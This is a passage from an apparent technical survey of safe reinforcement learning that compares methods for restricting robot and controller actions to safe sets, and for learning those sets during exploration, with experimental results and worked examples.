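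In practice, the collision rate was much lower than 2 per cent. Beaudin and colleagues compared their method with RAIL, an earlier safeguard that uses a simplified model of the robot to predict collisions. In the simulated task, an arm had to pick a can out of a cluttered bin and drop it into another.

| Method | Success | Time steps in collision | Time steps with an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
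| Policy alone | 73.3% | 31.3% | none |
| RAIL | 53.2% | 0.8% | 22.5% |
| X-Safe | 66.4% | 0.04% | 54.2% |

The paper's text gives the collision rate as 0.02 per cent instead of 0.04. X-Safe intervenes more often because the mask slows the arm near obstacles even when the proposed action is safe. When Beaudin and colleagues replaced the move towards the middle of the region with a stop, success fell to 44 per cent because the arm got stuck near obstacles.

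On a real arm with an obstacle in its usual path, the unprotected policy succeeded in 52 per cent of 25 runs and hit something in every run. With X-Safe it succeeded in 44 per cent and hit nothing, but successful runs took 97 seconds instead of 54. In the failed runs, the policy repeatedly pushed the arm towards the obstacle and the safeguard pushed it away. All of these experiments used policies that had finished training, so they did not test exploration with the safeguard.

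### Keeping the set and approximating the density

Stolz and colleagues truncate the policy's normal distribution to the safe set. If the set is a box, standard formulas give an exact sample, density and entropy, one component at a time. If it is a polytope, they still sample from the exact set, using resampling and hit-and-run, and approximate only μ, the share of the original distribution's probability mass inside the set.

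They approximate μ with two boxes, the largest that fits inside the polytope and the smallest that contains it. The true μ lies between the masses of the two boxes. A weighted average is often closer, with a weight of 1/2ᵈ on the outer box in d dimensions, because a polytope usually fills less of its outer box as d grows. In the tyre example, with a very wide bell curve, μ is proportional to the area:

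| Set | Area | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Safe set | 0.68 | none |
| Inner box | 0.36 | −47% |
| Outer box | 1 | +47% |
| Weighted average | 0.52 | −24% |

On the random polytopes that Stolz and colleagues used to compare samplers, the weighted average approximated μ most accurately in every dimension. Yet the agents often learned best with the outer box, which had the largest errors in three or more dimensions. Stolz and colleagues suspect that a very small μ makes the calculation unstable, so overestimating it is safer. If they are right, avoiding values near zero matters more than estimating μ accurately.

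Leaving out μ usually prevented learning. On the quadrotor with a polytope as the safe set, however, PPO learned slightly better without μ than with the approximations. It learned best with the exact density and a box in place of the polytope, even though the box leaves out some safe actions.

SAC also needs the derivative of a sampled action with respect to the policy's parameters. Stolz and colleagues write each action as the mean plus scaled noise and treat the noise as fixed, so raising the mean by 0.01 raises every action by 0.01. But the safe set doesn't move with the mean, so the limits on the noise shift when the mean does. For the cart's safe set [−1, 0] and a bell curve with mean −0.1 and standard deviation 0.5, raising the mean by 0.01 raises the average safe action by only about 0.0026, so this derivative is nearly four times too large. For a box, the standard formulas give the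 correct derivative.

For sets with several pieces, Stolz and colleagues propose covering the set with boxes and adding up their masses, but the number of boxes grows exponentially with the dimension. Their entropy formula mistakenly adds up the entropies of the boxes without weighting each by its probability. For a uniform draw from the two swerves, [−1, −0.5] and [0.5, 1], the formula gives −0.69, but the correct entropy is 0. Their experiments did not use this formula.

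### Mapping a box onto the feasible plans

The ray mask needs a centre and a few distances, and a planner can compute both without a list of inequalities. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control via Feasible Action Mapping* (Richter, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) applies this to an agent that chooses a target for a planner. A target is feasible if at least one plan reaches it within all the limits. Like the set of safe first actions, the set of feasible targets is a projection of the set of whole plans, so listing its inequalities would require eliminating variables.

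To find how far the set extends from a centre c in a direction d, the program solves one problem:

maximise β such that some permitted plan reaches the target c + βd.

The method finds a good centre by looking for the largest diamond-shaped ball that fits inside the set. In n dimensions, a single optimisation finds a plan for each of the ball's 2n corners. The agent's draw from the box then sets the direction to move from the centre and what fraction of the distance to the set's boundary to travel. Hit-and-run has to measure distances to the boundary many times per draw, but this method needs only one measurement because the randomness comes from the box.

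The draws are generally not uniform, and in long, thin sets they can be very uneven. For example, the two wheel speeds of the robot on the narrow ledge lie between 0 and 1 and differ by at most 0.01. If the program maps uniform draws from a square onto this strip, most rays from the centre point across the strip and soon hit its edge. Only about 4 or 5 per cent of the draws land more than 0.1 from the centre, although that region makes up 86 per cent of the set.

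Richter and colleagues reduce this crowding by turning the rays towards the long directions of the set. They fit an ellipsoid to all the permitted combinations of state and plan before training and use its shape to stretch the directions. In two dimensions, they can also choose the directions so that each angular slice of the set receives draws in proportion to its area. This makes the draws exactly uniform, although Richter and colleagues caution that they may still be uneven along the rays. The map preserves each point's fraction of the distance to the edge, and in any slice this fraction has the same distribution for uniform draws from the square and from the target set. Choosing the directions this way requires the corners of both sets, so it doesn't work when the planner defines the set only implicitly.

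They tested the map on a robot arm that plays table tennis. Every 32 milliseconds, the agent chooses a target position and velocity for each of eight joints, and a planner finds a movement that respects the limits on position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate of change of acceleration). Each plan must end in a state from which the joint can stay within its limits forever. The program computed the set of these states in advance, which was feasible because each joint has only three state components. Mapping and planning together took about 25 microseconds per joint, and at most 92.

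In simulation, Richter and colleagues compared this agent with one that could choose any target, reachable or not, and with agents that chose only one quantity per joint. In the basic experiment, their agent returned significantly more balls than the others, with more topspin and speed, but was no better at placing the ball. When the agents could decide only every 128 milliseconds, their agent was significantly better in 13 comparisons, up from 8 when the agents used the same learning algorithm but decided more often. No other agent was significantly better on any measure. A robot using the method has also won official matches against professional-level players.

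These results show that learning is easier when every choice is feasible. They are weaker evidence about safety, because the feasible set covers only the joint limits, and the agent had to learn by itself to avoid the table. The planner's model also does not include disturbances.

The target could instead be the first action of the plan, which also satisfies the paper's conditions. Zanon and Gros already have a suitable planner, because their margins for disturbances leave the constraints linear. For the pole at a lean of 0.5, the three-step planner accepted first actions from −1 to −0.433. The map would turn a number drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 into an action distributed uniformly over the accepted range, whereas a random cost tends to push actions to the ends. Richter and colleagues did not test this combination.

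### Learning the map

A neural network can also learn to turn simple random numbers into safe actions. Stolz and colleagues mention that Brahmanage, Ling and Kumar do this with normalising flows. These networks are made of invertible steps, and it is easy to calculate how much each step stretches the space, so they provide a density as the ray mask does. Other researchers train a network to generate feasible actions before the agent has a task. Richter and colleagues point out that such learned maps can handle non-convex and disconnected sets, for which their own map has no solution. However, learned maps don't strictly guarantee safety, because a network that has learned the set approximately can produce unsafe actions.

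If the safe set is disconnected, a continuous map will always make some errors. A box is in one piece, so a continuous map from it always produces a set in one piece. If the map reaches both swerves, it must also produce every action between −0.5 and 0.5, all of which hit the obstacle. Training can make these actions rare but cannot remove them, so the program still has to test each action or choose a side before it uses the map.

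Stolz and colleagues object that the resampling method of Hung, Sun and Hsieh still puts no limit on computing time. The method's second learning objective also discourages the agent from visiting states with few safe actions, even if the best policy passes through them.

### A single cut through the box

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* describes the safe actions in each state with one linear inequality, w·a ≥ b, which cuts the box of actions in two. A neural network chooses the cut by giving a vector u of length between 0 and 1:

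w = u/‖u‖, b = (2‖u‖ − 1)‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of w's components. The direction of u sets the angle of the cut. Its length determines how much the cut removes, from almost nothing near 0 to almost everything near 1. For the cart at distance 6 and speed 3, u = −0.5 gives a ≤ 0, which is exactly the safe set.

A single cut cannot describe every safe set, even for one motor. In the corridor example, the full range of actions is [−2, 2], and the safe set in the middle of the corridor is [−1, 1]. Any single cut that keeps some actions also keeps −2 or 2, which are both unsafe. The paper justifies the single cut for systems whose motion depends linearly on the action, including the corridor. The approximation should work better with short time steps, because the agent is less likely to be within one step of two limits at once.

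The filter network learns from simulated runs in a learned model to remove as few actions as it can. The experiments used a cart that balances a pole, with one action component, and a walking robot with six. In both tasks, the agent failed at least a hundred times less often during training than the comparison agents. On the walking robot, it earned about as much reward as a standard method that limits expected failures, but less than an agent without any safety mechanism. How the cut was described made a large difference. When the network on the cart task had to output w and b directly, it never learned a reliable filter. Doubling both numbers gives the same cut, and many cuts miss the box entirely, so the network had much more to search through.

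The method moves unsafe proposals to the nearest point on the cut, so they concentrate there, as with any projection. An agent could instead draw uniformly from the box until it gets a safe action. If the middle of the box is safe, at least half of the draws will be safe. Calculating the exact density requires the volume of the safe part of the box. This volume is hard to compute in general, but for six motors a standard formula needs only one term for each of the box's 64 corners.

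### What carries over from momentary constraints

The methods differ in what they require of the safe set and what they provide. None of the papers measures what share of safe actions the agent loses, so that column shows where losses arise instead.

| Method | Shape | Cost per action | Safe actions lost | Density | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set computed in advance (Li and colleagues) | Several polytopes | About 30 ms | None, for the assumed disturbances | No | Robust, for the steps computed |
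| Ray mask (Walter and colleagues) | Star-shaped | Several optimisation problems | Those that the computed S excludes | Yes, with a fixed centre | Robust, if S is correct |
| Sampled polytope (Beaudin and colleagues) | Polytope around the present position | Up to 12 rounds of 1,024 collision checks | Those behind the cuts | No, as the polytope depends on the proposal | Probabilistic, next position only |
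| Truncated bell curve (Stolz and colleagues) | Polytope or box | Sampling and a few optimisation problems | None for a polytope, some for a box | Approximate, exact for a box | As good as the given set |
| Feasible action mapping (Richter and colleagues) | Convex | About 0.025 ms per joint | None that the planner accepts | Yes | Permanent, without disturbances |
| Single cut (*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*) | Box with one cut | One network evaluation and a small optimisation | Depends on the learned cut | No | None |

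Some of the successes come from tasks that require little planning ahead. In two of the three tasks that Stolz and colleagues used, the agent steers around obstacles, and its next position is its current position plus its action, so it can always stop immediately. The robot arms of Beaudin and colleagues move in small steps among objects that stay still or nearly so. In such tasks, the agent can remain safe after any safe action by staying where it is, so the constraints on the immediate step already describe the safe set. The same methods would let the car from the first section get within 10 metres of the wall at full speed, because their constraints don't account for braking distance.

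The pendulum, the quadrotor and the car-following task do involve momentum. For these, the researchers first computed a safe state set, S, and derived the action constraints from it. A program can then apply a ray mask or a truncated bell curve exactly as it would for a momentary rule. These methods therefore also work for any system whose S can be computed, but computing S is the hardest part of the problem, and the methods don't make it easier.

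Feasible action mapping needs less, because it only requires that a plan exists. It still needs a terminal set, but that set can be much smaller than S if the plan is long enough to reach it. This makes feasible action mapping the most promising of these methods for sets that depend on the future, at least when those sets are convex. The evidence so far comes from joints that the planner treats separately, with two numbers to choose for each. A machine whose motors share a limit would need a map in more dimensions, which would make it harder to spread the samples evenly and would slow each optimisation.

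Obstacles remain a problem for all methods that map a box onto the set, because the safe swerves to the left and right have no common centre. An agent could choose a side at random and use a separate map for each, but the program would first have to find both sides and check that each contains a safe action.

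## What if the safe set has to be learned while exploring?

Random costs, ray masks and feasible action mapping all start from a model, and their guarantees hold only if the model and the disturbance set W are right. An agent that has to learn both from experience must explore to find out which actions are safe, but it may explore only with actions it already knows to be safe.

The solution is to start with a little knowledge. Suppose the car from the first section has new brakes, and the manufacturer promises only that they slow it by at least 5 metres per second every second. At 20 metres per second the car may then need 40 metres to stop, so the agent must treat any state with less room as unsafe. If it tests the brakes on an empty road and measures 8, the stopping distance falls to 25 metres. The agent can then treat states between 25 and 40 metres from the wall as safe at that speed,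 although it has never been in any of them.

This reasoning depends on the brakes working as well near the wall as they did on the empty road. Every method for learning a safe set needs some assumption like this to infer what is safe in places the agent has not visited from what it has already observed.

### What finite data cannot show

Zanon and Gros estimate a single disturbance set W for all states, so a gust measured in one state informs the estimate for every other state. Their method keeps a new disturbance only if it lies outside the convex hull of the earlier ones, because a point inside the hull doesn't restrict W any further. Solving one linear program is enough to check whether a point is inside the hull.

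To describe how far the agent can trust the estimate, Zanon and Gros define χ as the largest probability, over all states and actions, that the next state falls outside the predicted set. The estimate is right if χ = 0. The agent does not know χ, so they consider

η(D) = P[χ = 0 | D],

the probability, given the data D, that the prediction covers everything that can happen. Their "Fundamental Limitation" is that no finite amount of data can guarantee η = 1, unless the predicted set is the whole space or the designer adds assumptions about the system.

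The probability that the agent ever violates a constraint is at most 1 − η, even if it explores with random costs. This is because the robust planner can fail only after a disturbance outside W, which can occur only if the estimate is wrong.

This bound covers the whole infinite run, but it has no numerical value until someone computes η, which Zanon and Gros call difficult in general. The value of η also depends heavily on what the designer assumes. Suppose the gusts lie between −c and c, and the strongest of the 1,000 the agent has seen had size m. If the designer sets W to exactly ±m, η is 0 under any ordinary continuous model of the gusts, because a slightly stronger gust is almost certainly possible. If the designer widens W by 1 per cent, and assumes that the gusts are independent and uniformly distributed but knows nothing about the scale of c, 1 − η falls to about 0.00005. If strong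 gusts are rarer than the uniform distribution implies, the designer can be much less confident given the same data.

An η of 0 does not mean that a crash is near. For independent gusts from any continuous distribution, the next one falls outside the range of the previous n with probability 2/(n + 1), because each of the n + 1 gusts is equally likely to be the largest or the smallest. After 1,000 gusts, this probability is 0.2 per cent. But gusts outside the previous range never stop, and the agent should expect about 14 over the next million steps.

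When a disturbance falls outside W, the program moves the violated faces of W outwards until the set includes it. This increases the planner's safety margins, and the penalty on violations lets the planner still return a plan if no feasible one is left. The agent may still temporarily lose its guarantee. With gusts of up to 0.2, the balanced pole from earlier is safe up to a lean of 0.8. If a gust of 0.3 hits it at that lean, the lean rises to 0.9 despite full correction, and with the larger W only leans up to 0.7 are safe. If the air is then calm, full correction reduces the lean to 0.8 and then 0.6. Two more gusts of 0.3 would increase it to 1.1 and then 1.5, and the pole would fall. Zanon and Gros expect the agent to regain safety quickly in typical cases, but in this example that depends on the next gusts.

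### Safety as the ability to return

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) bases its definition of safety on the agent's ability to return to where it started, which lets it recover from its mistakes. The agent's belief assigns a probability to each environment it might be in. It leaves a home state and explores until a random recall time, then switches to a return policy. The exploration policy is δ-safe if some return policy brings the agent home with probability at least δ, averaged over the belief, the recall time and the chance events along the way.

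Under this definition, unlike the strict one, a policy that leaves a rover stuck in a crater can count as unsafe even if it breaks no constraint. The definition also allows some risk, because δ is usually below one.

Once some risk is allowed, a set of safe actions is no longer enough to describe safety. Moldovan and Abbeel prove this with a small example in which a safe policy and an unsafe one use the same action in the same state. Suppose a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing at each crossing. An agent that crosses once and comes back has a 98 per cent chance of surviving, but one that crosses 100 times has only a 37 per cent chance. With δ = 0.9, the first agent is safe and the second is not, so the safety of crossing depends on how often the agent does it. The strict definition avoids this problem by excluding any action that carries a risk.

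Suppose a valley has two exits, one of them fatal, and the agent does not know which. A way back exists in either case, but the agent cannot choose it reliably, so Moldovan and Abbeel require one return policy for all the environments the agent considers possible. Averaging those environments into a single model can also overstate the agent's chance of escape. Suppose a gate either always opens or never does, with equal probability. In the averaged model, each attempt succeeds half the time, so an agent that keeps trying is certain to get through. The agent actually has a 50 per cent chance of being stuck for good.

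Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard. They translate a standard logic puzzle into the problem of finding a way home. The puzzle is to set each variable to true or false so that every clause contains at least one correct choice. The way home leads through one state per clause, and the agent can leave a state only if at least one variable in that clause has the right value. A way home is possible exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The problem is hard because one unknown variable can open or block several passages at once. The proof does not depend on the shape of the safe set.

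Their algorithm therefore uses a stricter condition that is easier to check. It replaces the uncertain environment with the averaged one and subtracts a penalty wherever the agent is unsure what an action does. They prove that this never overestimates the probability of getting home. Suppose the return path contains a step that is always passable with probability 0.8 and never passable otherwise. The penalty for each attempt is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. In the averaged model, the agent needs 1.25 attempts on average, so the estimated probability of return is 1 − 1.25 × 0.32 = 0.6. The true probability is 0.8, so the estimated risk of failure is 0.4, twice the true risk. With this stricter condition, the algorithm only has to solve two tractable problems, finding the best return policy and finding the best exploration policy that satisfies the safety condition.

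Moldovan and Abbeel tested this in grid worlds where each square has a height from 1 to 5. The agent can drop any distance but climb only one level at a time, and it sees the heights of neighbouring squares. The safe explorer uncovered more of the randomly generated maps than explorers without a safety condition, which often got stuck.

They then simulated a rover on a real height map of Mars, 2 kilometres by 1 kilometre, for 15,000 steps. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only up to 5. The table shows how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy.

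| Required probability of return | Reduction in uncertainty | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| none | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater and learned less than half as much as the rover did under even the most cautious setting. A condition of 0.98 that used only the averaged model did as badly as no condition. All these numbers come from one piece of terrain, so the differences between safety levels could be smaller or larger elsewhere.

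The safety level also applies to only one plan at a time, because the published algorithm makes the agent's current state its new home before each new plan. With a level of 0.98, if 50 plans in a row each carried the full 2 per cent risk, the probability of being able to retrace the whole route could fall to 36 per cent.

### Keeping a way back with an uncertain model

Many machines don't need to be able to return to a single home state. A drone, for example, only has to be able to reach some region where it can hover safely. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the designer knows one such region and a back-up controller that works there. Its planner takes an action only if it can plan a way back to that region.

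The planner learns the rest of the system with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and a standard deviation σ for every state and action. σ is small near past observations and grows with distance from them. Koller and colleagues assume that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the prediction error is at most βσ at every point the planner uses. This holds if the unknown part of the system is smooth enough and the designer knows a bound on its complexity, which is needed to calculate β.

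At each step, the planner computes a chain of ellipsoids that should contain the real path. All of them must satisfy the constraints, and the last must lie inside the known safe region. The chain resembles the tube of robust MPC, but its ellipsoids are wider when the plan goes through less familiar states. More data narrow them, which allows the agent to go further.

Koller and colleagues' planner may fail to find a new plan at the next step. If it does, the agent can follow the rest of its previous plan and then switch to the back-up controller. The agent satisfies the constraints at every step of its run with probability at least 1 − δ. A 99 per cent guarantee for each step separately would be much weaker. If the steps failed independently, the agent could have as little as a 0.004 per cent chance of satisfying the constraints for 1,000 steps.

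In the first experiment, the agent explored the motion of a pendulum by always choosing the permitted state and action the model was least certain about. When the way back was only one step long, the agent could barely leave the known region and soon had little left to learn. Four steps worked best, while with five the ellipsoids grew so wide that the planner at first rejected many useful actions.

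In the second experiment, a cart had to move along a rail without dropping a pole. Each method had 48 attempts at each planning horizon. A planner that used the same kind of model but kept no way back failed in 87.5, 10.4 and 18.7 per cent of attempts when it planned 5, 10 and 15 steps ahead. The planner with a two-step way back never failed, but it performed well only at the longest horizon. At 15 steps its cost was 163, close to the other planner's 153, but at 10 steps its cost was 661 and the other planner's was 164.

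These results depend on more prior knowledge than the name "learning-based" suggests. Koller and colleagues designed the back-up controller using a linear version of the true system. They also set β to 2 instead of its theoretical value, which can be very conservative, so the guarantee does not strictly apply to the experiments.

### How far the known set can grow

As an agent learns more about its environment, it can safely enter more states, where it can learn still more. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) studies where this process ends. Its uncertain model assigns to each state and action a set of possible next states, which must include the true one. From this model, a program computes all the state–action pairs that are safe in the worst case. The agent tries all of these pairs, the new data make the model more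 precise, and the program recomputes the safe set. The process reaches an equilibrium when new data no longer enlarge that set.

Yang and colleagues prove that the safe set cannot grow without some assumption of continuity. The agent collects data only inside the set, but to enlarge the set it has to rule out dangerous outcomes for state–action pairs outside it. Yang and colleagues assume that the system is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that if two state–action pairs are a distance r apart, their next states are at most L·r apart. Once the agent has observed the next state for one pair, it can rule out any next state for the other that is more than L·r away.

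The program uses a simple test that may miss some of the outcomes it could delete, because finding all of them is as hard as finding cliques in a graph, which is NP-hard. The outcomes left in place slow the program down and make it rule out some safe actions, but they never make it allow an unsafe one.

The first test system was a double integrator, a vehicle whose acceleration the agent controls, with whole-number positions, speeds and actions. The true L was about 1.73. The agent began with exact knowledge of a few state-action pairs near the resting state and rough knowledge of all the others. The table shows how the outcome depends on the designer's assumed L. The second column gives the number of grid points that could still be the next state for a pair one grid step away from an observed pair.

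| Assumed L | Possible next states | Rounds until equilibrium | Share of the true safe set found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 9 | 8 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 9 | 10 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 13 | 2 | 1.08% |
| 2.50 | 21 | 1 | 0.84% |

Between 1.90 and 2.00, the share of the set that the agent found fell from all of it to about a hundredth. This is probably because the number of possible next states rose from 9 to 13, and one dangerous state among them is enough to rule out an action. The agent's initial knowledge mattered just as much. It found the whole set when it started with exact knowledge of 39 pairs, but only 0.44 per cent of the set when it started with 15.

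On a pendulum, the agent found about 52 per cent of the safe set with the standard settings but only 10 per cent when its initial model was somewhat less precise. Yang and colleagues cannot tell how much of the loss comes from the simplified test and how much from the limits of what any agent could safely learn.

The agent never broke a constraint, and it never can if the initial model is correct and L is large enough. If L is too small, the program may delete the true outcome and approve a fatal action. Yang and colleagues suggest starting with a high value and lowering it until the method finds a reasonable solution, without going below the true constant. Data can show that L must be at least as large as the steepest change observed so far, but no finite data set can exclude a steeper change somewhere else. The same limitation applies to W in Zanon and Gros.

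Random disturbances make the problem harder, because the agent cannot learn the outcome of an action by trying it once. Hashimoto and colleagues instead estimate the probability of staying safe. They assume that the probability of reaching any set of states is a weighted sum of known features of the current state and action. Their program fits the weights to the data and subtracts a margin for uncertainty to keep the estimate cautious.

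Hashimoto and colleagues' main statistical warning is against using the same data twice. A program that searches many candidate sets and keeps one that looks safe may have found one that looks safe only by luck. They therefore use one data set to propose a safe set and an independent one to certify it. The agent may not learn from the certification data, and each new proposal needs fresh data. The policy that collects the certification data also may not depend on the current shield, which comes from the first data set, so the agent cannot rely on its newest safe set while gathering evidence for the next one.

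They tested the resulting shield on a modified version of Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to swing back and forth to climb out of a valley. Over 30 runs with each of two learning algorithms, the shield raised the share of runs without any violation from 30 to 100 per cent. The number of runs that reached the goal rose from 23 to 28 with one algorithm but fell from 23 to 20 with the other, perhaps because the shield prevented some of the large swings that the car needs.

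### Random exploration needs the whole boundary

The methods above try to learn the whole safe set, but a particular policy may need only a small part of it. Massiani and colleagues identify where an estimated safe set must be correct when a filter uses it for closest-point projection, which replaces each action the policy proposes with the nearest action in the set. The estimate must contain the truly safe action nearest to each proposal. It must also exclude the critical set, their term for the unsafe actions at least as close to the proposal as that safe action. Errors elsewhere don't affect the filter.

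The cart at distance 6 and speed 3 has the safe set [−1, 0]. If the policy proposes 0.4, the nearest safe action is 0, and the critical set contains the actions above 0 and up to 0.8. If the estimate wrongly included 0.9, the filter would still choose 0. If the policy proposes −0.5, which is safe, the critical set is empty and the position of the boundary does not matter.

A policy that draws uniformly from all actions can propose any unsafe action, so every unsafe action in every safe state is critical. The estimate of the safe set has to exclude all of these actions. It must also contain every safe action, because otherwise the filter will replace some safe draws.

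Massiani and colleagues compared the two cases on a simulated hovercraft with one state variable and one action. With a simple linear policy, the agent collected 196 samples in 20 episodes. Its estimate missed 43 per cent of the safe state–action pairs, yet the filtered actions differed from the ideal ones by only 2 per cent of the action range on average, and by 10 per cent at most. With a uniformly random policy, the agent collected 197 samples and its estimate missed only 9 per cent of the safe pairs, but these mattered because the random policy would have used those actions too.

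The sample sizes were almost equal because the whole problem has only two dimensions. In larger problems, the difference could be much larger. Suppose a machine has six motors, and a program divides the five-dimensional boundary of its safe action set into patches, with ten along each dimension. The program then has 100,000 patches to check in every state. With a fixed policy, which proposes one action per state, it would need to check only the patches near that action. If the boundary is smooth, the program can infer many patches from their neighbours, but it still has to get all of them right.

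Random exploration also makes small errors in the estimated safe set dangerous. If 1 per cent of the estimated set is unsafe, an agent that draws uniformly from it has less than one chance in 20,000 of avoiding the unsafe actions for 1,000 steps. A policy that stays far from those actions may never take one. An inner approximation, which contains only safe actions, would protect a random explorer but exclude some safe actions.

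The hovercraft agent was allowed to fail while it learned. It failed four times with the linear policy, the last time in episode 15. The experiment therefore shows how much an agent has to know about the boundary, but not how it could learn this safely.

### How much each guarantee promises

Some methods guarantee safety with certainty, some guarantee it with high probability, and others give no guarantee. Every guarantee depends on assumptions that the agent cannot fully check.

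| Method | Promise | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | No violation at any step | A correct initial model, a large enough L, no random disturbances |
| Zanon and Gros | No violation at any step | W contains all future disturbances |
| Koller and colleagues | No violation in the whole run, with probability 1 − δ | A known bound on the unknown part of the system, a working back-up controller |
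| Moldovan and Abbeel | Return home with probability δ, for each plan | The belief is accurate |
| Hashimoto and colleagues | Safe for a limited number of steps with high probability, for a certified set | The right features, independent certification data |
| Massiani and colleagues | None during learning | |

Only Yang and colleagues, and Zanon and Gros, guarantee safety in the strict sense. Zanon and Gros also show how doubt about their main condition weakens the guarantee, through the 1 − η in their bound. Koller and colleagues give a formally weaker guarantee, but it may be more useful in practice, because a machine that fails in one run out of a million could be safer than one whose perfect guarantee depends on a guessed W.

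Some of the perfect records in the experiments are also purely empirical, because Hashimoto and colleagues, like Koller and colleagues, tuned the uncertainty margin by hand instead of using the value from their theory. If the attempts were independent, 48 without a failure would still be compatible with a failure rate as high as about 6 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, and 30 safe runs with a rate as high as about 10 per cent. Either rate would be too high for a drone that flies near people.

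### Seeking information or drawing at random

Moldovan and Abbeel's rover and Koller and colleagues' pendulum used directed exploration rather than random exploration, which means they chose the actions expected to give the agent the most information. For the pendulum, these were the actions with the largest σ, and for the rover, they were the ones expected to reveal the most about the terrain.

Directed exploration wastes fewer trials than random exploration. Suppose an agent has divided its safe actions into 100 regions and must try each once. If it always picks an untried region, it needs 100 trials. If it picks uniformly at random, it needs about 519 on average, because towards the end most draws land in regions it has already tried. Moldovan and Abbeel saw a similar problem in their experiments. The best exploration policies under their safety condition were usually random, and the agent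 sometimes wandered without learning much. They removed the randomness by picking, among the actions the policy might take, the one with the best chance of returning.

A directed explorer also needs to know less about the safe set. It only has to find one informative action that it can prove safe, whereas drawing uniformly from the set requires knowing its entire boundary. But the most informative actions are often the hardest to prove safe, because a large σ makes an action both more informative and harder to certify. This conflict arose with the pendulum when the five-step plans became too uncertain to use.

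Random exploration can expose model errors that directed exploration misses. If the model is too confident about some region, directed exploration tends to skip it and may never reveal the error. Random draws will eventually reach the region if the safety test allows it, but the test relies on the same model and may be too optimistic there as well. Random draws also have a probability density, which many learning methods need and which an action chosen by maximising σ lacks.

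None of these experiments compared directed and random exploration within the same safe set, so the size of the difference is unknown. The comparison would be easy to make with Koller and colleagues' planner. Its guarantee depends only on the constraints, so the designer could replace the search for large σ with Zanon and Gros's random cost and change nothing else. An agent could also use both, seeking information while the known safe set is growing and exploring at random once it stops.

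Shields often produce something between the two. In the Mountain Car experiment, the agent chose among three actions, at first almost always at random. When it drew an unsafe action, the shield replaced it with the safe action that had the highest estimated value. In a state with one unsafe action, a uniform draw led to the safe action with the higher estimated value two thirds of the time and to the other one third of the time. If two actions were unsafe, only one action was left. With one unsafe action, redrawing until the action was safe would have given both safe actions the same chance, and with only three actions to draw from, this would have taken almost no extra computation.
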